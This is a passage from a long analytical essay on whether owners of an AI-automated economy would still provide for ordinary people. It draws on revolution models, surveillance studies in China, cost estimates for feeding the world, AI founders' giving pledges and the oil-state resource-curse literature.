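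This sketch's most important omission is punishment for failed rebellion. In the sketch, a failed rebel loses only a year's income, whereas real governments imprison or kill people. In the third case, a punishment as bad as losing about 27 units of income, hardly more than the necessary payment itself, would reduce that payment to zero. A year in prison would probably be enough, so a 5% chance of success might win the public nothing.

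The sketch also assumes that people can act together. Everyone would benefit from a successful revolution whether or not they took part, so each person would rather let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how organisers overcome this problem by appealing to ideology, rewarding people who join, and denying the gains to people who don't. In Vietnam, the communist-led Viet Minh disapproved of private property but gave land to peasants who cooperated, and could withhold it from those who didn't. Even so, people rarely sustain collective action for long.

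The assumption that half of output would survive may be far too optimistic for an economy that runs on AI. Peasants who seize a field can farm it, but people who seized a data centre might be unable to run it, or the owners might have deleted the models. If only a tenth of output survived, the payment in the third case would fall from about 25 to about 5.

People could, however, threaten to wreck the data centre instead of taking it over. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that a threat is not believable if carrying it out would hurt the people who make it more than backing down would. In their extreme example, citizens demand all the elite's money and threaten to blow up the world, themselves included, and the elite can safely refuse. But people who get nothing from a data centre lose little by destroying it, so the threat becomes more believable as owners provide less.

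The chance of success could also rise. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. He notes that this might give rulers a reason to keep the public on their side, but it would also give dangerous weapons to people with other aims.

### Why a payment is worth less than a right

People in power who pay others because of a threat can stop paying when the threat ends. They can promise to continue, but they will later decide for themselves whether to keep the promise, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a commitment problem. A shop can sue a customer who doesn't pay, but citizens usually can't do this to a ruler who controls the courts.

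Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this problem in *A Theory of Political Transitions* to explain why elites have given people the vote instead of just money. In their theory, the threat of revolution is strong only at certain times, such as recessions, when people have less to lose. Suppose, in the first case in the table, that a revolt would certainly succeed this year but would be impossible for the following nine. Revolting would bring each poor person about 50 a year, or 505 over the decade. If they stayed quiet, they would earn 200 over the decade, or still only about 281 if the rich handed over the economy's entire output this year. Since no single year's payment can match the gain from revolting, the rich have to offer something that lasts.

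The right to vote can last because it lets poor voters set taxes themselves instead of relying on the rich to do it. Acemoglu and Robinson compare it to a post-dated cheque, which a trader can cash without having to hope that the customer will choose to pay.

People can also lose the vote. In the 2000 theory, the rich may stage a coup if they would lose more from taxes under democracy than from the disruption of a coup. This is more likely in unequal countries, where voters want higher taxes on the rich. Argentina introduced universal male suffrage in 1912 and lost its democracy to a coup in 1930. It regained democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983, after losing it again in 1955 and 1976.

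Automation could make a coup more attractive as well as easier to carry out. If nearly all income went to owners, they would have more to gain by ending redistribution. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, warn of a loop in which inequality gives elites more influence, and governments then do less to reduce inequality. They think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed this up.

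Ordinary people would therefore do better to win lasting rights before automation is complete, while others still need them. People in today's democracies have an advantage because they already have the vote, and an owner would have to take it away. They could also use their votes to get property. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistributing assets can make democracy more stable if the change is hard to reverse. People who own land, or who can earn more because of their education, want less redistribution later, so the rich have less reason for a coup.

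This advice is harder to follow in an automated economy. Education loses most of its economic value if AI does the work, even though nobody can take it back. Shares in AI firms would keep their value, but a government could cancel them. Attempting the reform can also be dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as cases where the prospect of redistribution may have encouraged the rich to act first.

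### Surveillance as a substitute for provision

Rulers can also prevent a revolt by stopping people from organising one. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that dictators often pay for public services because they don't know who their most determined opponents are. Schools and clinics may persuade moderates not to join these radicals, even though they won't win over the radicals themselves. If surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

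Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase gave local police databases of residents, tools for monitoring websites, and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted their local police, who could stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras.

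Xu compared counties that had a completed system with counties that did not, before and after completion. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups and any change that affects both equally. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the system. Their trends before completion were similar, which supports that assumption.

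After the first phase, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties with a completed system than in those without one, depending on the statistical method. The second phase raised political arrests by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, although the numbers are small and cover only cases that human rights groups managed to record. The gap in arrests lasted at least four years but had closed by 2017. Xu suggests the police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or people may have learned to hide.

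Provision grew both in counties with surveillance and in those without, but more slowly where surveillance was in place. In the main comparison, welfare spending per county grew by about 31 million yuan less than elsewhere and spending on agriculture by about 10 million less, while security spending grew by about 29 million more. Education spending showed no clear difference. The shortfall in provision was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so counties were probably not just moving money to the police. After the cameras arrived, counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but Xu found no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment.

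These results fit Xu's theory, but some of the evidence is indirect. Xu used the ministry's awards for excellent police work to identify which places finished the first phase early. Those places may have had keener police forces, which would have spent more and arrested more people anyway. Xu also used harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign of government support for farming, but harvests depend on many other things.

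Xu doesn't measure whether surveillance prevents protest, but *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests this for facial recognition. The paper matches news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts by place and date. In the three months after an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

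Beraja and colleagues found that when the weather made protests more likely, less unrest followed in places where the police had already built up more facial-recognition AI. They used weather because the police can't control it. Simply comparing places with more and less of this AI would be misleading, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by these places being richer or more modern.

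This is good evidence that the technology reduces protest, though it does not show that people became more content. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI. Comparisons between dictatorships suggest that digital repression usually makes older methods more effective rather than replacing them, and that regimes that rely on it last longer, although this is only a correlation.

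Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of those they did hire had skilled desk jobs. This is an early sign of the change feared by people who think rulers will need fewer helpers. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler's fear of protest can therefore strengthen AI firms, which gives rulers and firms a reason to work together.

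Unlike AI owners, Chinese county officials have careers that depend on preventing protest and a limited budget, so they can use money saved on welfare elsewhere. Xu restricts the theory to stable dictatorships that don't live on oil or similar income, partly because governments without such income have to be more careful with money. The owners of a highly automated economy would be under much less pressure to choose between welfare and surveillance. In the example with an average income of 1,000, they could spend 2.5% of output on feeding the public and another 2.5% on watching it, and still have 95% left.

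## Why owners might provide goods, and what it would cost them

Those percentages are illustrative, but real prices suggest that feeding everyone would take an even smaller share of a very rich economy. In 2025 a healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 per person per day, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026), a summary of the UN's annual survey of world hunger. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* explains that this is the lowest cost of local foods that meet dietary guidelines. The figure is in international dollars, each of which buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States.

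The world had about 8.23 billion people in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). At $4.28 a day per person, a healthy diet for all of them would have cost about $12.9 trillion that year. World output was $210.3 trillion in the same kind of dollars, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the food would have taken 6.1% of it. If output grew tenfold and the food cost the same, the share would fall to 0.6%.

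People also need housing, clothes, medicine and transport. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) reports that the World Bank treats $28 a day as a standard of prosperity. This is a reasonable price for a modest but complete living standard. The Bank described an earlier version of the standard as close to a typical person's income in a country that is just becoming high-income. The $28 is in 2021 prices, or about $33 after US inflation since then. A cheaper alternative is the Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, which the news site Nukta gives as $8.30 a day, or about $9.90 in 2025 prices.

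| Standard of living | Daily cost per person | Yearly cost for everyone | Share of 2025 output | Share if output were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy diet only | $4.28 | $12.9 trillion | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Upper-middle-income poverty line | about $9.90 | $30 trillion | 14% | 1.4% |
| Prosperity standard | about $33 | $99 trillion | 47% | 4.7% |

Most people now buy their own food, so no single group has to pay these sums. But if only owners had an income, they would have to pay for everyone. World output would take 24 years to grow tenfold at 10% a year and 78 years at 3%, and there would be more people to provide for by then. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 10 billion in 2060, which would add about a fifth to the cost.

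The last column assumes that prices don't rise as the economy grows. That is a fairly safe assumption for food. A healthy diet costs about the same in high-income countries ($4.20 a day) as in lower-middle-income ones ($4.36), although the rich countries produce far more per person. Food might even get cheaper, because 70–75% of what consumers spend on it pays for processing, transport, selling and other work after it leaves the farm, and machines could do much of that work.

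Land is harder to provide because nobody can make much more of it. Owners might want the same fields for solar farms, data centres or private estates, and rents could then rise as fast as output. If a fifth of the prosperity standard goes on rent, and rents rise tenfold along with output, the cost of providing the standard would fall from 47% of output to about 13%, rather than to the 4.7% it would reach if rents stayed the same. Much of that rent would go back to owners who held land, but they would still have to give up the use of the land people lived on.

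### Why a low price is not a reason to pay

When the cost is low, a weak motive could be enough, but owners would still need one. The world already fails to provide some help that would cost very little. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. It estimates that direct payments of $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate there from 12% to 1%. This is 5.5 times the amount by which the payments would reduce poor people's total shortfall below the poverty line, because officials can't see exactly who is poor and some of the money would go to the wrong people. A worldwide programme would cost roughly $350 billion a year, or about 0.3% of global output.

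Billionaires alone could afford to nearly end extreme poverty. Their wealth grew by 16% in 2025 to $18.3 trillion, according to an Oxfam figure reported by Fortune (2026). That gain of about $2.5 trillion is seven times the yearly cost. Much of their wealth is in shares, which they could not sell all at once at the current price, but they would need to sell only about 2% of their wealth a year.

This is good evidence against assuming that rich people will pay for something just because they can easily afford it. However, most people in extreme poverty can't vote in rich countries, go on strike against those countries' companies or threaten their governments. Their case shows what happens when altruism is almost the only motive. Owners who lived among the people they had replaced might also pay because they feared a revolt, needed customers, wanted allies against rival owners or had to obey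 voters.

Fear of a revolt could give owners reason to feed everyone even if a revolt were unlikely. If feeding everyone cost 0.6% of output and a revolt would cost owners half a year's output, the food would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of revolt by 1.2 percentage points. But surveillance might lower the chance as much for less money, and owners who only needed to prevent a revolt could stop paying for food once a revolt had no chance of succeeding.

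### Whether owners need customers

Many people think owners would have to keep the public out of poverty, because otherwise nobody could buy their products. Henry Ford, who paid high wages and sold cars to the masses, is the usual example. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) presents a model of when owners would tax themselves to keep their customers.

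People in the model rank all goods by need and buy one unit of each, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. If they become poorer, they keep buying the necessities and stop buying the luxuries at the end of the list.

There are two ways to make each good. Anyone can use the old technology, which takes *c*<sub>O</sub> units of unskilled labour per unit of the good. A single owner controls the new technology, which takes only *c*<sub>N</sub> but also needs a fixed number of skilled staff to run the business. The unskilled wage is set at 1, so if the owner charged more than *c*<sub>O</sub>, other people would make the good the old way. He therefore charges exactly *c*<sub>O</sub> and keeps the difference, *c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub>, on each sale.

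AI then replaces the skilled staff. This saves every owner the salaries of those workers but eliminates the middle class. All workers now earn the same unskilled income, *l*, and the owners whose goods only skilled workers could afford have no customers. Owners have all the political power in the model, so they can set a tax *t* on their own profits, and the government divides the revenue equally among the workers as a basic income.

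Suppose each worker buys *G* goods. Spending must equal wages plus the basic income *z*, so *c*<sub>O</sub>*G* = *l* + *z*. The tax raises *z* = *t*(*c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub>)*G*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*G* = *l* / (*c*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *t*) + *c*<sub>N</sub>*t*)

For illustration, let *l* be 10, *c*<sub>O</sub> be 1 and *c*<sub>N</sub> be 0.2. All the amounts below are per worker:

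| Tax on profits | Goods sold | Basic income | Owners' total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 35.7 | 25.7 | 2.9 |

With no tax, each worker spends 10 on ten goods, and the owners make 0.8 profit on each good, or 8 per worker. A 50% tax takes 4 of that, which the government pays out as a basic income. People spend the 4 on four more goods, which bring the owners another 3.2 in profit. The government takes half of that and pays it out too, and the process continues until the basic income reaches 6.7.

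The owners pay 6.7 in tax and get back only 5.3 in extra profit, because each additional good costs 0.2 to produce. In slides for an earlier talk, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy* (2024), Saint-Paul makes the general point that a dollar given to the public can't bring owners more than a dollar of new profit. Owners as a group therefore lose by paying people to be their customers.

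A single owner can still gain from a tax, because everyone else pays most of it. In the example, the owner of the fifteenth good sells nothing without a tax, since workers can afford only ten goods. If he could set policy alone, he would choose a tax of about 42%, just enough for workers to afford his good. He would then make 0.47 per worker instead of nothing. The owner of a necessity would choose no tax, because everyone buys his product anyway.

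The result changes when owners compete for influence. In Saint-Paul's model, each owner can offer a policymaker money for each possible tax rate, and the policymaker chooses the rate with the highest total offer. A 42% tax would cost the owners of the first ten goods a total of 3.3 per worker, while the owners of the next five would gain only 2.3. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid the makers of luxuries. Because total profit always falls as the tax rises, they can do this at any tax rate, and competition between lobbyists drives the basic income to zero.

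This matters for the fourth link in the chain because real AI owners are more likely to compete for influence than to obey the maker of one luxury good. But politicians also need votes. Saint-Paul suggests treating greater influence for workers as if the maker of a more luxurious good were in charge, since workers and luxury makers both want higher transfers.

Saint-Paul also considers owners who might prefer to block AI. If the government couldn't collect a high enough tax, a luxury maker in charge might keep skilled people in jobs that AI could do, so that they could still afford his product. If popular pressure made a large basic income unavoidable once AI arrived, the makers of necessities would instead try to block AI. In both cases, some owners would resist the replacement of workers, the first link in the chain, out of self-interest.

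The zero basic income in the model shows that the need for customers would probably not be enough to make owners pay. Real owners might still pay out of altruism or because people could revolt, both of which the model leaves out.

Even this motive depends on workers earning something. If *l* is zero, the formula gives zero goods at every tax rate up to 100%, because without sales there are no profits to tax and therefore no basic income. The owners' total profit after tax always equals *l* − *c*<sub>N</sub>*G*, which is what people earn by working minus what it costs to make the goods they buy. If people earn nothing, the owners lose money on every good those people receive.

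The goods in the model still take some unskilled labour to make, so an economy with no labour would produce nothing. But the conclusion would be the same if the owners' machines did this work. If owners handed out money and took it back in their shops, they would end up with the same money and fewer goods. One owner could still profit if the government taxed the others and people spent the money on his product, but an owner with enough influence to arrange this could ask the government to pay him directly.

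*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on an internet forum, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay describes a world in which about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. These owners could trade goods made by their machines with each other "and leave everyone else to fend for themselves".

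An economy could work even with so few customers. A factory that made a million cheap phones a week would lose its value, but its owner could use the chips, energy and machines to make other things. Rich people can spend almost any amount on spacecraft, research or weapons, so output that now goes to ordinary households would go to these uses instead.

People whom the owners ignored might still trade with each other, as a reader suggested in the comments on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan for Econlib (2013). A builder could still build for a farmer, and the farmer could still feed the builder. If they kept enough land, energy and materials, they would be no poorer than they are now. But Caplan predicts in the post that if AI could do all human work for nothing, people with only their labour to sell would starve unless they got charity or tax money. They couldn't go back to farming because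 they would have no land to farm.

### Rival owners and voters

Rivalry might help the public if owners competed for its support. In 2026, AI firms and investors on opposing sides spent money trying to win over American voters. But an owner gains from courting people only if they can help him against his rivals, for example with votes, skills or a willingness to fight.

Competition can also discourage generosity. Suppose two owners start equally rich and earn 30% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away a tenth of each year's income and so grows at 27%. After 30 years, the first is twice as rich as the second. But if the second owner gave away only 0.6% of his income, about the share that would feed everyone in an economy ten times as large as today's, he would be only about 4% behind. Competition could therefore explain why owners refused to pay for comfortable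 lives, but it would be a weak reason for letting people starve, unless the owners were at war and a few per cent might decide the outcome.

The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* dismissed a plan by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tax capital and pay everyone an income, on the grounds that it would depend on kindness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that if the public can vote, it doesn't need owners to have any reason to give. He argued that states collect taxes by threatening force, and that citizens keep their votes even if their labour is worth nothing.

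Christiano added that owners, too, depend on the state to enforce their legal titles. AI systems that reliably obeyed orders would strengthen whoever was formally in charge of them. He didn't see why this should favour owners over a government that legally controls the army and has the power to tax.

The essay's author answered that governments, companies and citizens restrain themselves today because they all need each other. If that need disappeared, the institutions might continue for a while out of habit, but people in power would gradually discover how much they could get away with. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who wants to build a private army now has to recruit many people in secret, and one of them may go to the police, while a machine army would have no recruits who could inform on its owner.

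Christiano accepted that a world without coups or revolutions would need stronger formal checks on power. But he doubted that democracy in the United States survives mainly because workers receive about 60% of income.

He is right that a tax is not a gift, and this is the best reason to expect provision in existing democracies, even if, as Carvalho argues, elites would have no reason to support a basic income. The remaining disagreement is whether voters would still control the government after it stopped needing their work. The evidence on strikes, armies and revolts suggests that this need has helped protect democracy, but not that democracy would collapse without it.

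Elections mainly protect the people who can vote in them. The United States has 342.6 million people, about 4% of the world's population. If most of the profits from AI went to American companies, American voters could tax those profits and pay themselves a generous income while everybody else received nothing. *The benevolence of the butcher* raises this problem with Altman's plan, which would pay a basic income to Americans even if American firms took over jobs abroad. Other countries could tax whatever those firms sold or owned within their borders, but not if the firms stopped doing business there. Rich democracies could already end most extreme poverty abroad for a fraction of 1% of output, but their voters have not demanded it.

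The essay's own proposal is to give people a share of control as well as income. Everyone would hold a piece of a cryptographic key, a secret code that the AI would need before it obeyed an order. Thousands or millions of people acting together should be able to stop an order by withholding their pieces, but no individual should be able to paralyse the country that way. The author doesn't know how to do this and thinks it would probably be possible only within a single country. People could use their share of control to defend their income, whereas a share certificate would be worthless if the owners stopped honouring it.

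### How much altruism would be enough

If owners become rich enough, a few generous ones might be able to support everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses this argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* to reassure people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks a few owners are unlikely to capture the benefits of AI, but says people would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei has promised to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

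The joke depends on enormous growth. At the offer price, the shares held by Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if split equally. A tenth of one founder's stake would be $2 billion. At a 5% return, it would pay $100 million a year, or a little over one cent for each person on Earth. The prosperity standard costs about $12,000 per person a year, so that tenth would have to become about a million times more valuable to cover it.

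The forum post *on owning galaxies* disputes the assumption that today's property rights would survive such a transformation. If they didn't, shares might become worthless, and a promise to give them away would then be worthless too.

The comments on Caplan's post include a less extreme version of the argument. If rich people earned a thousand times today's typical income, each could support ten other people at today's typical standard of living with 1% of their income. This is correct, but 1% would be enough to support everyone else only if at least about one person in eleven were rich. If only one in a hundred were, each would have to give away about 10% to support the other 99.

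The cost also falls on fewer people if some owners refuse to pay. In an economy ten times as large as today's, feeding everyone would take 0.6% of output. If the willing owners received a tenth of all income, they would have to give 6% of it, rising to about 61% if they received only a hundredth. In an economy a thousand times as large, owners with a hundredth of all income could feed everyone for about 0.6% of their income, or provide the prosperity standard for 4.7%. So the claim that very little altruism would be enough is probably true at the levels of wealth Alexander imagines, but much less certain during the first few decades of automation, when people would be losing their wages.

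Another commenter on Caplan's post noted that voluntary giving tends to raise too little because preventing starvation is what economists call a public good. An owner who wants everyone to have enough to eat gets what he wants even if someone else pays, so each may wait for the others. An owner has less reason to wait when he can see exactly whom his money helps. With 10,000 owners, each would be responsible for feeding about 823,000 people, and an owner who cared about them might not risk that nobody else would feed them. But indifferent owners would pay nothing unless a government made them.

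The largest relevant promise so far is the Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that employees' donations can be matched up to three to one.

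These sums are very large for charity but very small compared with the cost of feeding the world. The $112 billion would buy everyone a healthy diet for about three days, or perhaps six, since a US dollar buys more food in many poor countries than in the United States. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. That is about a tenth of the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. If all of it went to that cause, it would help a great many people, but it could not replace the wages of a large country.

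The founders could also change their minds. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that Anthropic's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. The pledge's value also depends on the share price. It was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price in October and $112 billion at the offer price in November, and it could fall just as quickly. People who depended on the gifts for food would be worse off if Anthropic had a bad year.

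The pledge also doesn't commit the money to people who lose their jobs to AI. The charities hoping for donations from Anthropic's employees work on causes from global health to animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A donor may also give to their own nonprofits. Fortune reported in November that most of the money Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit.

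Amodei has written that it might also be feasible for rich companies to pay their employees "even long after they are no longer providing economic value", and that Anthropic was considering several options for its own workers, Fortune reports. Such payments would be generous, but an AI company with few employees could make them without helping anyone else.

The pledges are still evidence that some owners are willing to give up most of their wealth without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that owners would give up power, since the founders' pledge covers only wealth. Amodei goes further in a passage quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, where he recalls the sense of obligation felt by industrialists such as Rockefeller and Carnegie and writes that leaders of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

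## Oil states as the nearest existing case

No country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI, but some governments already live on oil, which takes few workers to produce. An oil field needs engineers, drillers and guards, but its owner can sell the oil abroad even if no one else in the country is educated, healthy or employed. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, put fuel exports at 46% of Kuwait's economy and 34% of Saudi Arabia's in 1995. Oil states therefore offer some evidence about how rulers treat people whose work and taxes they can do without.

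### The theory of the rentier state

Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. A rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi added two conditions in a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. The government must receive the rent directly, and only a few people may be involved in generating it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. A country that depends on coffee exports would not count, because growing coffee takes many workers and the money goes to the growers.

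Luciani's part of the theory is that a government that taxes its people has to listen to them, because they will ask what they are getting for their money. If the government lives on oil instead, it can leave them untaxed, and they will ask for less of a say. Ross found two further arguments in studies of particular countries. Oil pays for jobs and favours that dull the demand for democracy, and it lets a government crowd out independent businesses and associations that might organise against it. He added the possibility that oil pays for more police and soldiers.

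Not everyone accepts the argument about tax. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but rarely demands for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power.
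2. Once AI can do people's work, governments and companies will make their money from AI, and people will lose most of their power to threaten anyone.
3. In the long run, governments and companies do what their incentives favour.
4. They will therefore stop paying for schools, wages and welfare, and most people will be unable to support themselves.

Drago and Laine are unconvinced by the usual reply that some jobs will always need a person. Parents may well want human teachers, but that won't help the teachers if nobody has a reason to fund schools.

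Drago and Laine defend the claim about incentives with a longer history, in which rivalry between states decides which kinds of society survive. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could have bronze weapons ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. They think democracy has done well since industrialisation partly because educated, free people made countries rich and strong. If AI made countries strong without such people, states that kept investing in their people could fall behind.

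Oil states are evidence about step 1, mostly about the half that concerns money, but they can't show whether AI will replace people. If rulers look after people because they need their taxes, then rulers with oil should share less power with their people and spend less on them. The evidence is much better for the prediction about power than for the one about spending.

### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

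Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of the economy. Oil wealth predicted a lower score five years later, even after allowing for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On his estimates, a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. The effect was larger in poor countries. A new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower scores, which fits Beblawi's definition.

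The tests of why oil has this effect are less convincing. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. These results are all in the direction the theory predicts, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

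A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, described in Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), gives more direct support to the argument about tax. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely afterwards, while those in a "windfall" group did not.

Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy without any oil, and no list of control variables can fully account for its history. A common remedy is to add country fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each country with itself at other times. When Ross added them to his 2001 analysis, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a weakness he reports in a footnote.

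In their 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to examine 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource wealth rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo also found no general harm to democracy in fixed-effects models of up to 163 countries. In one of these models, oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

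Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison when the whole world is changing. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratised much more, and the oil states might have done the same without oil.

Andersen and Ross also argued that oil began to matter politically only when governments got the money. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, which makes much of Haber and Menaldo's long record of little use for judging oil's political effects. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rents from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

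An analysis that allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980 found clear harm to democracy afterwards, even with fixed effects. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers.

The estimated effect is not very large, and it depends on the year chosen for the change. An increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years with 1980 as the chosen year, and by 4.7 points with 1984. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation was the cause but say they can't prove it.

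Private companies collect most of the profits from AI today, as they once did from oil. Oil did no measurable harm to democracy in that period. The harm appeared when undemocratic governments took the money for themselves. If that was the cause, an autocracy that nationalised its AI firms, or depended on taxing them, would be much more like an oil state than the United States is now.

Later work mostly favours Ross, although he wrote one of the main reviews of the dispute himself. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it varied a good deal between regions. Many countries' records have gaps, often for the years that matter most. When Lall (2017) filled these in statistically, the results supported Andersen and Ross. According to Ross's review, a high level of oil wealth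 seems to protect autocrats, but a sudden rise or fall has no consistent effect, perhaps because rulers save in good years and spend the savings in bad ones.

The best remaining objection is that particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa have created the appearance of a worldwide pattern, as Smith and Waldner (2021) argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Ross's original results contain a hint of this. Controlling for whether a country was in the Middle East cut his estimate of oil's effect by about 40%, and controlling for the Arabian Peninsula instead cut it by 60%, though the estimate remained statistically significant.

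On the other side, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries whose oil output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after peak production, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in these decades, so the gain relative to the general trend is a better measure. It averaged 9 percentage points after 15 years. If the gains occurred in many regions, a purely regional explanation would not easily explain them.

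Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, but that substantial evidence shows oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The safest reading is probably that oil helps autocrats avoid sharing power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

### What oil rulers give their people

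The evidence is much weaker for the prediction that rulers will also neglect people's welfare. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so something else must explain the difference.

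Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers share the money out of fear and would keep it if they faced no serious threat. The sultan of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south of the country. They find that this pattern, the revolution constraint, fits most of the Gulf monarchies. Drago and Laine accept the finding but don't expect it to help people under AI. They think AI surveillance and drones would end the threat, and because of the commitment problem, the payments could then stop too.

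King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia responded to such a threat in 2011. In February and March, after uprisings had overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, he announced about $130 billion of new spending, which he planned to spread over several years. The total was close to a fifth of a year's national output, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. The plan included 500,000 homes, higher pay for public employees, help for the unemployed and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

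The government also banned demonstrations, filled Riyadh with police on the day activists had chosen for a protest, and arrested scores of protesters and critics. Hardly anybody turned up in the capital, although some of the Shia minority protested in the east. Nobody can say how much of the quiet was due to the money and how much to the police. In China, Xu found that provision grew more slowly where surveillance improved, but the Saudi king had enough money to increase both at once.

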